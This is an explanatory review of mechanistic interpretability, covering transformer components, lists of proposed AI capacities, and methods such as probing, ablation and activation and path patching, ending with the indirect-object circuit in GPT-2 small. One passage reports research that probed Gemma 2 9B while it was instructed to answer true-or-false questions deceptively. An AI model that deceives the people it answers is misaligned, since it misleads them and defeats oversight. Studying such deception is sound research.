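# Mapping the functional capacities of AI systems onto transformer components

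## Transformer components and the capacities proposed for them

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Nearly all are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each contain the same few kinds of component. These models can recall facts, do arithmetic and learn a new task from a handful of examples. Some researchers think they also understand other people's beliefs or can report on their own internal states. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, have tried to identify which parts of a model produce which of these abilities, much as neuroscientists have assigned functions to regions of the brain for more than a century.

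A *capacity* here is something people say a model can do, such as recalling a fact, and is defined by the tasks that measure it. A *component* is a named part of the architecture, such as an attention head or a whole layer. A *mapping* is a claim that particular components carry out a particular capacity, wholly or in part. The meaning of such a claim depends on how a transformer works and on where the capacity's name comes from.

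### From prompt to prediction

To complete the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" correctly, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A lookup table called the embedding then turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. If a prompt mentions Dallas and ends with "is", the vector for "is" holds no information about Dallas at this stage. A model with no layers would have to predict the next token from "is" alone. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that such a model can at best approximate a table of how often one token follows another.

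The layers supply the rest. Each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and every component takes its input from that stream and adds its output back. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, a survey of research on the subject, write one layer as two additions. Let xᵢ be the vector at position i as it enters the layer, and leave aside a rescaling step, layer normalisation:

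yᵢ = xᵢ + Σₕ headₕ(x₁, …, xᵢ)

zᵢ = yᵢ + MLP(yᵢ)

The vector zᵢ then enters the next layer. The sum runs over the layer's attention heads, which work in parallel. Implementations usually join the heads' results into one vector and multiply it by one matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to running each head separately and adding the outputs. Without that equivalence, it would make little sense to speak of a single head's contribution.

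An attention head moves information from earlier positions to the current one, and it has four matrices for the purpose. The query matrix Q turns the vector at the current position into a query. The key matrix K turns the vector at each position so far into a key. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The value matrix V extracts the content to move, and the output matrix O puts the weighted sum of that content into the form that the head adds to the stream. Up to a scaling constant:

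headₕ(x₁, …, xᵢ) = O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ V xⱼ, where Aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(Q xᵢ · K xⱼ)

In the example, a head whose query at "is" matches its key at "Dallas" would put most of its weight on "Dallas" and copy part of the stream there into the stream at "is". Q and K determine only where the weight goes, while V and O determine only what a source position contributes once it has that weight, so a researcher can study the two pairs separately.

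The MLP layer, a small feedforward network, works on one position at a time. One matrix projects the vector up to a larger set of values, the neurons. An activation function suppresses the weak ones, and a second matrix projects the result back down to the width of the stream. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how such a layer could store a fact. In its idealised case, one neuron activates when the stream contains both "Golden Gate" and "Bridge", and the down-projection from that neuron adds "in San Francisco". An MLP layer at "Dallas" could add "in Texas" the same way.

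After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector at "is" into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If the model predicts correctly, "Austin" has the highest probability.

### What the wiring fixes and what it leaves open

In the equations, an MLP layer has access to only one position, so whatever the model works out at "Dallas" can reach "is" only through an attention head. Any capacity that combines information from different places in a text therefore depends on heads. This suggests a division of work in which heads mainly fetch information, and MLP layers mainly transform it and recall facts. Beckmann and Queloz adopt roughly this picture, citing intervention studies that locate most factual enrichment in the MLP layers, which also hold more than two thirds of a model's parameters. Heads do some of this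 work too, since V and O transform the content they carry, and Beckmann and Queloz note that heads recall some facts while routing them.

Little else follows from the architecture. All components add their output to the same stream, where it stays available to every later layer unless some component cancels it, so a head in layer 3 may supply information to layer 4 or layer 30. When one head moves information that another has already moved, the pair behaves more like a single unit, which Elhage and colleagues call a "virtual attention head".

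The residual stream is also crowded. A typical MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber those dimensions by a hundred to one. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons clear space by reading information from the stream and adding its negative back. Such a component could matter to many tasks without carrying out any particular one.

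Crowding also affects what a single neuron represents. Researchers use the word *feature* for a property of the input that a network represents, and many suppose that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A five-dimensional space has room for only five directions at right angles to one another, but for many more if they can overlap slightly. Storing more features than dimensions in this way is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in tiny networks trained to compress 20 artificial features into five numbers and then reconstruct them. A purely linear network kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. A network with a simple nonlinearity at its output did the same when the features were active most of the time. As the features became rarer, it began to store extra ones in overlapping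 directions, at first as pairs pointing opposite ways. Overlap causes interference, because an active feature also produces a faint signal for the features it overlaps with. But rare features are seldom active at the same time, and the nonlinearity filters out much of the noise.

Superposition would explain why many neurons are polysemantic, or respond to several unrelated things. It is less certain how far the toy result applies to real language models, as the 2022 paper acknowledges. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, object that most work on superposition has assumed sparse and uncorrelated features, whereas in ordinary text features such as Texas and Austin tend to occur together.

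Heads have a similar problem because the vectors that Q and K operate on contain many features, which lets one head perform several operations at the same time. Beckmann and Queloz call this computational superposition. A head found doing one job on one set of prompts may therefore do other jobs on other prompts.

### Where the lists of capacities come from

If the architecture does not supply a list of functions, researchers have to bring one. In their survey, Zheng and colleagues take theirs from an account of human problem-solving in which a person recalls relevant knowledge, identifies what the problem contains, reasons, and prepares an answer in words. They sort the attention heads described in the literature into these four stages. For example, they place previous-token heads and retrieval heads under identifying the context, and induction heads, which continue a pattern that occurred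 earlier in the text, under reasoning. They present the stages as an analogy.

Other lists come more directly from the study of human cognition. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists ten faculties, two of which combine the other eight. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also lists ten abilities, but takes them from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistical work on intelligence tests. The eight cognitive functions in the CogQA dataset also draw on the study of human cognition.

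Beckmann and Queloz start from philosophical accounts of understanding as the grasp of connections, and distinguish three tiers of understanding. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) derive 14 "indicator properties" that a system might have from neuroscientific theories of consciousness. Four of these come from global workspace theory, according to which specialised modules share information through a common store of limited capacity.

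| List | Origin | Items | What defines an item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Stages of human problem-solving | Knowledge recalling; in-context identification; latent reasoning; expression preparation | The job of an attention head |
| Burnell and colleagues | Psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science | Perception; generation; attention; learning; memory; reasoning; metacognition; executive functions; problem solving; social cognition | Performance on tasks, compared with a sample of adults |
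| Hendrycks and colleagues | Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory | General knowledge; reading and writing; mathematics; on-the-spot reasoning; working memory; long-term memory storage; long-term memory retrieval; visual processing; auditory processing; speed | Performance on tasks adapted from tests for people |
| Beckmann and Queloz | Philosophy of understanding and interpretability findings | Conceptual; state-of-the-world; principled understanding | A form of internal organisation: a feature, a learned link between features, a compact circuit |
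| Butlin and colleagues | Theories of consciousness, plus agency and embodiment | Recurrent processing (2 indicators); global workspace (4); higher-order theories (4); attention schema (1); predictive processing (1); agency and embodiment (2) | A computational property of the system |

The last column matters most for a mapping. Burnell and colleagues define their faculties by what a system accomplishes and deliberately leave open how it does so. They also recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, so a high score for memory might come from a search tool or a file of notes, with no corresponding head or MLP layer to find. Butlin and colleagues distrust behavioural tests because developers can train a system to imitate human behaviour while it works quite differently inside, so their indicators describe its internal workings. *Identifying indicators of consciousness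 in AI systems*, a 2025 article on the same method, treats such indicators as evidence that should raise or lower one's confidence that a system is conscious. An indicator of this sort is not a capacity that a task can measure, so evidence for it has to concern the organisation of the network.

The lists also classify the same abilities differently. Hendrycks and colleagues treat theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others, as a kind of on-the-spot reasoning, while Burnell and colleagues treat social cognition as a composite of several faculties. A researcher trying to locate theory of mind in a transformer would expect different results depending on the list. There is little reason to think that either classification fits transformers. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll abilities reflect how test scores vary among people, and abilities that vary separately in people could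 share all their machinery in a network. The word "attention" can also cause confusion, since the psychological faculty and the attention head have little in common beyond the name.

Zheng and colleagues, in their survey of heads, assign the stage of knowledge recalling to certain heads, whereas Beckmann and Queloz put most of the recall in MLP layers. The disagreement arises partly because Zheng and colleagues classify only heads, so they could hardly assign a stage to anything else. They report that most known special heads belong to the two middle stages, and attribute this to the field's interest in how models use context. The distribution may therefore reflect what researchers have looked for more than what the heads do.

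### Choosing the unit

The simplest units to work with are the architecture's own components, such as heads and layers. A researcher can remove one (ablation) or replace its activation with one from another run (patching) without first deciding what it represents. Layers are coarse, however, and may contain dozens of heads and thousands of neurons with nothing in common.

A circuit is a set of connected parts that together produce a behaviour. Zheng and colleagues note that some researchers take the parts to be components such as heads and neurons, while others take them to be features, which need not line up with any component. To find features, many researchers train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. One such direction in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge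 in several languages and in images. Beckmann and Queloz recount that when researchers forced this direction's activation to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Such a direction need not correspond to any single neuron. Because the autoencoder reproduces the original activations imperfectly, a mapping onto its features is partly a mapping onto an approximation of the model.

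Because of superposition, many researchers had given up on neurons as a unit of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that this was premature. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, on subject-verb agreement, for example whether it favours "are" over "is" after "The parents". When they held all but about 200 neurons at their average values, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the right verb. This circuit is about as compact as those they obtained from sparse autoencoders.

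Circuits for subject-verb agreement were about a hundred times smaller when built from the values inside the MLP layer, before the down-projection, than when built from the layer's output. This is probably because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a significance that individual coordinates of the residual stream lack. Subject-verb agreement is a narrow and regular task, and broader capacities might well need larger circuits, whichever unit is used.

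### One neuron and the capital of Texas

Arora and colleagues also studied the Dallas question, using the chat version of the same model and a set of 50 questions of that form. Anyone can check from the model's answers whether it can name the capital of the state containing Dallas. To find the parts involved, the researchers traced which neurons contributed most to the answer. They identified 257 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons, then picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into six groups, with labels such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had found matching groups in a different model in 2025, using learned features instead of neurons, which is some evidence that the grouping does not depend on which of the two is used.

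The description of one layer 23 neuron in the "say a capital" group linked it to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. By scaling the neuron's activation between zero and twice its normal value, the researchers could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state (for example, from "Austin" to "Texas") for most of the 50 questions.

This neuron seems to push the output towards naming a capital, whichever capital the rest of the network has made available. That is a narrower role than looking up state capitals. A model that answers "Texas" has still made the step from Dallas to its state, so that step does not depend on this neuron. The neuron probably doesn't store the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas either, since changing it had a similar effect on questions about other states. When the "Texas" group was suppressed, by contrast, the model still named state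 capitals, but those of other states.

The descriptions were a less reliable guide than the interventions. The researchers hand-picked the 23 neurons, partly because their descriptions made sense. The descriptions in one of the six groups, "state", were as plausible as the rest, but scaling that group up or down did not change the model's top answer.

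## What would support or refute a mapping

Researchers labeled the neurons in the Dallas experiment by observation, which means recording what goes on inside a model and interpreting it. Intervention means changing something inside the model and measuring the effect on its output. Both kinds of method have produced evidence for mappings, but their results often conflict.

### Attention patterns

An attention pattern is the set of weights Aᵢⱼ that a head gives to the positions so far. Patterns are easy to plot, and many look meaningful. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) recount how researchers found heads that link a verb to its object, or "her" to "lawyer", and came to treat such patterns as explanations. Then in 2019, Jain and Wallace showed that very different patterns could lead to the same prediction. That year, Michel and colleagues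 removed heads one at a time and found that those with the largest weights were not necessarily the most important.

The equation for a head suggests why, since what a head adds to the stream depends on both its attention weights and the content, V xⱼ, that they multiply. Many heads put most of their weight on the first token of a text, whatever it is, a pattern called an attention sink. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens, so a large weight on it adds very little to the stream. Someone who looked only at a plot of these weights might conclude that the first token was crucial when the head was having almost no effect. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks are useful because they stop information from different positions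 mixing too much.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, directly tested the link between attention weight and behaviour. They added a constant to every head's scores at articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which raised the attention on these tokens by 16–24%. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or a small Llama model, and gains and losses roughly cancelled out in OPT-1.3B. The researchers confirmed the extra attention only at a distance of five tokens but looked for its effects at 40 to 90, which weakens the result.

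### Probes, and why a model need not use what they find

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations. If a probe can tell from the stream at "Dallas" which state the city is in, the stream contains that information in some form.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that a probe may detect something that only correlates with the property being studied, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. A sufficiently powerful probe may also learn to compute the property itself instead of reading it from the model's activations. One safeguard is to train a second probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well as the first, the first probe's accuracy is better evidence of the probe's capacity to learn than of what the model represents.

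Even a sound probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. A probe might read "Texas" from the residual stream at "Dallas" after the last layer, but nothing in that stream can then affect the prediction at "is", because no attention heads remain to carry it there. At earlier layers, attention heads can still carry the information, but later components may not read the direction the probe found, or they may get the same information from somewhere else.

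Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches of this kind in a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. They trained it to count up to ten black shapes. In the final layers, probes read the count with more than 90% accuracy from the patches that contained shapes, but replacing the activations there did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the same patches, but copying one shape's activation from an image with two shapes into an image with only that shape changed the answer from 1 to 2. Probes can therefore miss components that affect the answer, and high probe accuracy does not show that a component affects it.

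*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model that the researchers had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked sparse autoencoder features by how closely each aligned with a truthfulness probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only two features were in the top 16 of both lists. Removing 16 features that ranked fairly high on both changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing sets that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random sets changed 1%. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap between shared and probe-only features narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. The shared features still had the larger effect, but the size of the difference seems to depend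 a good deal on the setup.

### Reading vectors and weights as words

Another observational method, the logit lens, needs no extra classifier. It takes the unembedding matrix, which the model uses only after the last layer, and applies it to a vector from an earlier one:

logits at layer ℓ = U hₗ

Here U is the unembedding matrix and hₗ is the residual stream after layer ℓ. For the Dallas prompt, "Texas" might score highly in the middle layers and "Austin" only later, which would suggest an order of steps. But earlier layers may store information in a form that the unembedding matrix decodes poorly. The tuned lens refines the method by training a correction for each layer to match the model's final output. Barez and colleagues warn that this can hide the intermediate steps by making the readings resemble the final answer. Neither lens tests whether later components use the words it displays.

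Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, apply the same idea to weights, so they do not have to run the model at all. Their method, MAPS, computes one large matrix for each head. With vectors written as rows, it is

M = E W_VO U

where E is the embedding matrix, W_VO is the product of the head's value and output matrices, and U is again the unembedding matrix. Each row of M belongs to a token the head might copy from, and the entries in the row indicate how strongly the head would then promote every other token. To find heads that turn countries into capitals, the researchers take a list of pairs such as France and Paris. They calculate the share of pairs for which the capital is among the highest-scoring tokens in the country's row (the top 10 for most models). A head with a share of at least 15% counts as implementing the relation, a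 threshold they chose partly by comparison with randomly initialised heads.

To check these scores against actual behaviour, the researchers ran Llama 3.1 8B on short prompts such as "This is a document about England" and recorded which tokens each head promoted. The correlation between the two measures across heads was 0.84 for countries and capitals, but only 0.37 for mapping a word to its last letter. MAPS leaves out the query and key matrices, so it indicates what a head would write if it attended to "France", but not when it would do so. The method also covers only operations that pairs of single tokens can express, and it identifies few heads in early layers.

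### Removing a component

Ablation is the simplest intervention. The researcher replaces the component's output and measures how much worse the model does. Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a set of prompts, which keeps whatever the component contributes on every input and removes only what varies between inputs.

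The choice of replacement value can matter a great deal, because a replacement removes the information that the component supplied and can also act as false information for later components. Li and Janson (2024) call these effects deletion and spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. A zero, for example, may be a value that later components never received in training. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least damage. In GPT-2 small, on a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name, the damage for the median component was 11% of what zero ablation caused and 33% of what mean ablation caused. Much of the harm in a typical ablation study may therefore come from the replacement value, which can make components look more important than they are.

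### Copying an activation between two runs

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate activation patching with "The Colosseum is in", which the model should complete with "Rome", and "The Louvre is in", which leads to "Paris". If the first is the clean prompt and the second the corrupted one, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
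2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the chosen component's activation with the saved one and let the later layers compute from there.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from "Paris" towards "Rome".

This tests whether the component is enough to restore the clean behaviour. Patching in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, tests whether the clean behaviour needs the component. Heimersheim and Nanda call the two directions denoising and noising. (Causal tracing, an early variant, produces the corrupted run by adding noise to the prompt's embeddings.)

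To compare components, researchers usually rescale the result:

normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is a score for the output, commonly the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. Suppose the logit of "Rome" minus that of "Paris" is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, and patching one MLP layer into the corrupted run brings it to 2. The normalised effect is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75, so the patch has restored three quarters of the difference. When the patch is made into the clean run instead, an effect of 1 means that it left the behaviour intact, and an effect of 0 means that it removed it.

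The number can be misleading because a patch that broke the model, making both cities equally likely, would bring the difference to 0 and the effect to 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the logits of the two answers separately. Barez and colleagues note that the ratio also becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted scores are close together, and that it can fall below 0 or rise above 1.

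The components that patching can identify also depend on the pair of prompts. The Colosseum and Louvre prompts are in the same language and both call for a location, so a component that handles the language or the request for a location will have a similar activation in both runs. Patching that component changes the output little, even if the answer depends on it heavily. Pairing the Colosseum prompt with an Italian translation would instead identify the components that handle language.

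### When two components work together

The table gives the normalised effect of patching for three ways an answer could depend on two components, A and B. It covers the simplest case, where each component either carries the right signal or doesn't. "Break" means patching from the corrupted run into the clean one, and "restore" means the reverse.

| How the answer depends on A and B | Break A only | Restore A only | Break both | Restore both |
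|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices (OR) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both are needed (AND) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Each contributes half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose two components, A and B, can each supply the signal that a behaviour needs. If either is enough, breaking A changes nothing because B still supplies the signal, but restoring A in a corrupted run brings the behaviour back. A researcher who only ablated components one by one would conclude that neither contributes to the behaviour. If both are needed, breaking A destroys the behaviour, but restoring A alone doesn't bring it back because B is still corrupted, so a researcher who only restored components one by one would miss both.

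Evidence that a component is necessary is therefore not evidence that it is sufficient, or vice versa. A set of components can also be necessary or sufficient when none of its members is. In the OR case the pair is necessary but neither component is, and in the AND case the pair is sufficient but neither component is. Individual effects can't simply be added either. In the OR case, restoring A alone recovers 100% of the behaviour and so does restoring B alone, which would sum to 200%.

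Heimersheim and Nanda compare the AND case to a later head that depends on an earlier one. The OR case resembles self-repair, in which other heads make up for one that a researcher has ablated. Researchers can address this by testing components in pairs, but the number of pairs grows quickly. Qwen3 4B, a small model by current standards, has 1,188 heads and MLP layers, and therefore about 705,000 pairs.

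### Carrying a signal and producing it

Restoring a late component's activation can make that component look sufficient by itself, even when it depends on earlier ones. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer responds to the combination by promoting "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron's activation is enough to bring back "Prize", because the saved activation comes from the clean run, where the head had already copied "Nobel".

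Patching locates points where a signal is present and affects the output, but the signal may have originated elsewhere. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to get closer to the origin by copying weights instead of activations. They take a base model and a version of it tuned to follow instructions, give both the same input, and copy one component's weights from the tuned model into the base model. The component still receives only what the base model's earlier layers supply. If the base model now behaves more like the tuned one, tuning must have written something useful into that component.

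Because following an instruction involves a whole response, Sun and colleagues do not score a single next token. They first find a direction in the residual stream that separates prompts with an instruction from the same prompts without it. The score F is the similarity between the stream and that direction at one chosen layer. The effect of a component has the same form as the normalised effect in ordinary patching:

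effect = (F in the base model with the copied weights − F in the base model) / (F in the tuned model − F in the base model)

The clearest results come from Llama 3.2 3B when it is instructed to answer in capital letters. Activation patching identified mostly attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching identified mostly neurons in early layers. Ablating a few of the heads sharply reduced the model's ability to follow the instruction, but restoring them recovered little of it. The heads were necessary but not sufficient, as expected of components that pass on a signal from elsewhere. The early neurons did well on both tests. The researchers also traced each of the 20 top-ranked heads back to the neurons that supplied it. On average, weight patching had already identified about half of those neurons. Across six kinds of instruction, the average was about a third.

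The method compares two models, so it can find the "origin" of a capacity only in what tuning changed, and it would miss a capacity the base model already had. For heads, Sun and colleagues copied only the query and output matrices, because several heads may share the key and value matrices. A head that tuning altered mainly in its value matrix would therefore look less important than it is. They also studied only six kinds of instruction for which they could find a reliable direction. Even so, the contrast between heads and neurons is a good reason not to conclude that a head produces a capacity just because patching the head restores it.

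### The tests

No single experiment settles a mapping. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, describes a pattern of supporting results: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and these results hold on new examples. The table lists seven tests and the result that would count against a mapping in each.

| Test | Procedure | Result that counts against the mapping |
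|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Ablate the component and measure the capacity | Performance holds up, even when likely backups go too |
| Sufficiency | Restore the component in a corrupted run, or ablate everything else | Little of the capacity returns or survives, even with the component's supposed partners in place |
| Specificity | Ablate the component and measure other capacities | The others suffer about as much |
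| Double dissociation | Ablate A and B in turn and measure capacities 1 and 2 each time | Both ablations do more harm to the same capacity, or each harms the two alike |
| Matched random controls | Ablate random components of the same number and type | They do about as much damage |
| Transfer | Repeat the experiment on new prompts, datasets and models | The effect disappears on other measures of the same capacity |
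| Account of the computation | State what the component takes in and adds, then change its input | Its output, or the model's, does not change as the account predicts |

**Necessity and sufficiency.** Barez and colleagues define necessity as the share of performance that ablation removes, and sufficiency as the share that survives when only the proposed components are active. Isolating components is a harder test than restoring one in a corrupted run, where the rest of the network still works and can supply whatever the original and corrupted prompts have in common. Few mappings pass perfectly. Barez and colleagues estimate that a typical circuit explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, so the size of an effect is usually more informative than a label of necessary or unnecessary.

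**Matched random controls.** Removing almost any large part of a network does some harm. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore measure necessity relative to a control set, drawn at random from outside the circuit, with the same numbers of heads and MLP layers:

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

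Removing the same number of random features is not always an adequate control. In the truthfulness experiment on Gemma, removing random features changed only 1% of answers, but most features of a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given input, and removing an inactive feature does nothing. The features that ranked high only for the probe were a stricter comparison.

**Specificity.** Elhelo and Geva ablated up to 150 of the heads that MAPS had ranked highest for turning countries into capitals in Pythia 12B, an open model. Accuracy on capitals fell from 97% to 0%, but was 95% when they removed random heads instead. Average accuracy on control tasks stayed at about 90%. The heads for comparatives such as "faster" were less specific, since ablating them also reduced accuracy on the control tasks from 92% to 63%. The control tasks were a fairly easy test, because the researchers had selected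 ones that shared few heads with the task being tested.

Li and Subramani got a much less favourable result with tasks that they had not selected in this way. They used two automated methods to find circuits for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions, in five models. For most tasks, ablating the circuit did more harm than ablating the control set. But with the first method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits for the other five tasks. With the second method, the gap was 5.4 points. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLP layers, so the result is stronger evidence against mappings to whole layers than against mappings to particular heads. Circuits of individual neurons were far more specific to their tasks, but they were inconsistent across examples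 of the same task. Neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one example.

**Double dissociation.** Suppose that ablating component A halves a model's arithmetic score but leaves its recall of facts intact. A may carry out arithmetic, or arithmetic may be more fragile than recall, so that almost any damage would affect it first. If ablating component B impairs recall but leaves arithmetic intact, fragility cannot explain both results. Neuropsychologists reason the same way about patients with different brain injuries. Li and Subramani's comparison uses similar logic, holding the task fixed and varying the circuit. Most of the circuits they built from heads and MLP layers would fail by that measure.

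**Transfer.** Strictly, patching results hold only for the kind of prompt that produced them. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B that is an attention sink on text from Wikipedia but not on code from GitHub. Researchers who tested it only on encyclopedia articles could have dismissed it as idle. Results should also hold when the method changes, but Li and Subramani found that they often do not. When they applied their two methods to the same task, the circuits overlapped by 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical. Circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. Failure to transfer to another model is less serious than failure on new prompts, because two networks may organise the same capacity differently, and the mapping would then be true of only one of them.

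**An account of the computation.** A component that passes every test so far might supply the main information the capacity depends on, or it might only adjust the strength of a signal that other components produce. To settle its role, researchers must specify what it reads from the residual stream and what it adds, precisely enough to test. If a head turns a country into its capital, replacing the content it copies from "France" with the corresponding content from "Egypt" should make it promote "Cairo". If it still promoted "Paris", or promoted capitals in general, the account would be false, even if ablating the head left the model unable to name capitals.

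## Picking the right name in a sentence

After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", most readers expect "Mary". John, the subject, appears twice, while Mary, the indirect object, appears once. Researchers call the task of predicting "Mary" indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small does this. OpenAI released the model in 2019, and its 12 layers of 12 heads make it tiny by current standards. Their map of 26 heads is still the most detailed of its kind, and later researchers have tested it repeatedly.

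Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated name. Over 100,000 sentences the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. These figures compare only the two names, however, and the right name's average probability was 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model, presumably because it counted an answer as right only when the right name was the top prediction overall.

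### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for everything downstream. A head that writes the answer directly can then look the same as one that matters only because a later head depends on it. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to tell the two apart. They paired each sentence with another from the same template that had three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. To test whether one head (the sender) directly affects some later part of the model (the receiver), they would:

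1. Run the model on both sentences and save all activations.
2. Run it on the original sentence with the sender's output taken from the three-name sentence and every other head frozen at its original output, and record what would reach the receiver.
3. Run the original sentence once more, giving the receiver that recorded input and letting everything after it compute normally.
4. Measure the change in logit difference.

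With the other heads frozen in step 2, the sender can influence the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLP layers. The receiver may be the final logits, or the queries, keys or values of chosen heads. Wang and colleagues began at the logits and worked backwards to the early layers. They first identified the heads that wrote the answer, then looked for the heads that fed into those, and so on.

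### What the heads read and write

The table follows the order of computation. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Group | Heads | Where it attends in the example | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | From "went" to the first "John" | A record at "went" that "John" came before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | From the second "John" to the first | The position of the first "John" |
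| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | From the second "John" to "went" | The same position |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | From "to" to the second "John" | A signal that turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | From "to" to "Mary" | A higher logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | From "to" to "Mary" | A lower logit for "Mary" |
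| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Varies; usually earlier names | A higher logit for "Mary", mostly once the name movers are gone |

**Duplicate-token and induction heads.** Both groups detect that John has appeared before. Duplicate-token heads find the first "John" directly, while induction heads find the word after it, using the record left by the previous-token heads. Induction heads usually help to continue a repeated pattern, but here their output indicates a position. When Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from sentences where the first "John" was in a different position, the logit difference fell by at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but not the position had less than 8% of that effect. These heads therefore pass on the position of the repeated name and hardly any information about which name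 it was.

**S-inhibition heads** carry information from the second "John" to the end of the sentence, where it enters the name movers' queries. This information includes both the name and its position. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. For example, swapping the names in the first clause inverts the position signal but leaves John as the giver.

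| | Original position | Inverted position |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The logit differences in the table are roughly the sum of two independent effects:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one. T is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the inverted name. When both were inverted, the model chose John almost as strongly as it had chosen Mary.

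**Name mover heads** put an average of 59% of their attention on the right name. To check that these heads copy whatever they attend to, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer and multiplied it by a head's value and output matrices, then by the unembedding matrix. For each name mover, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

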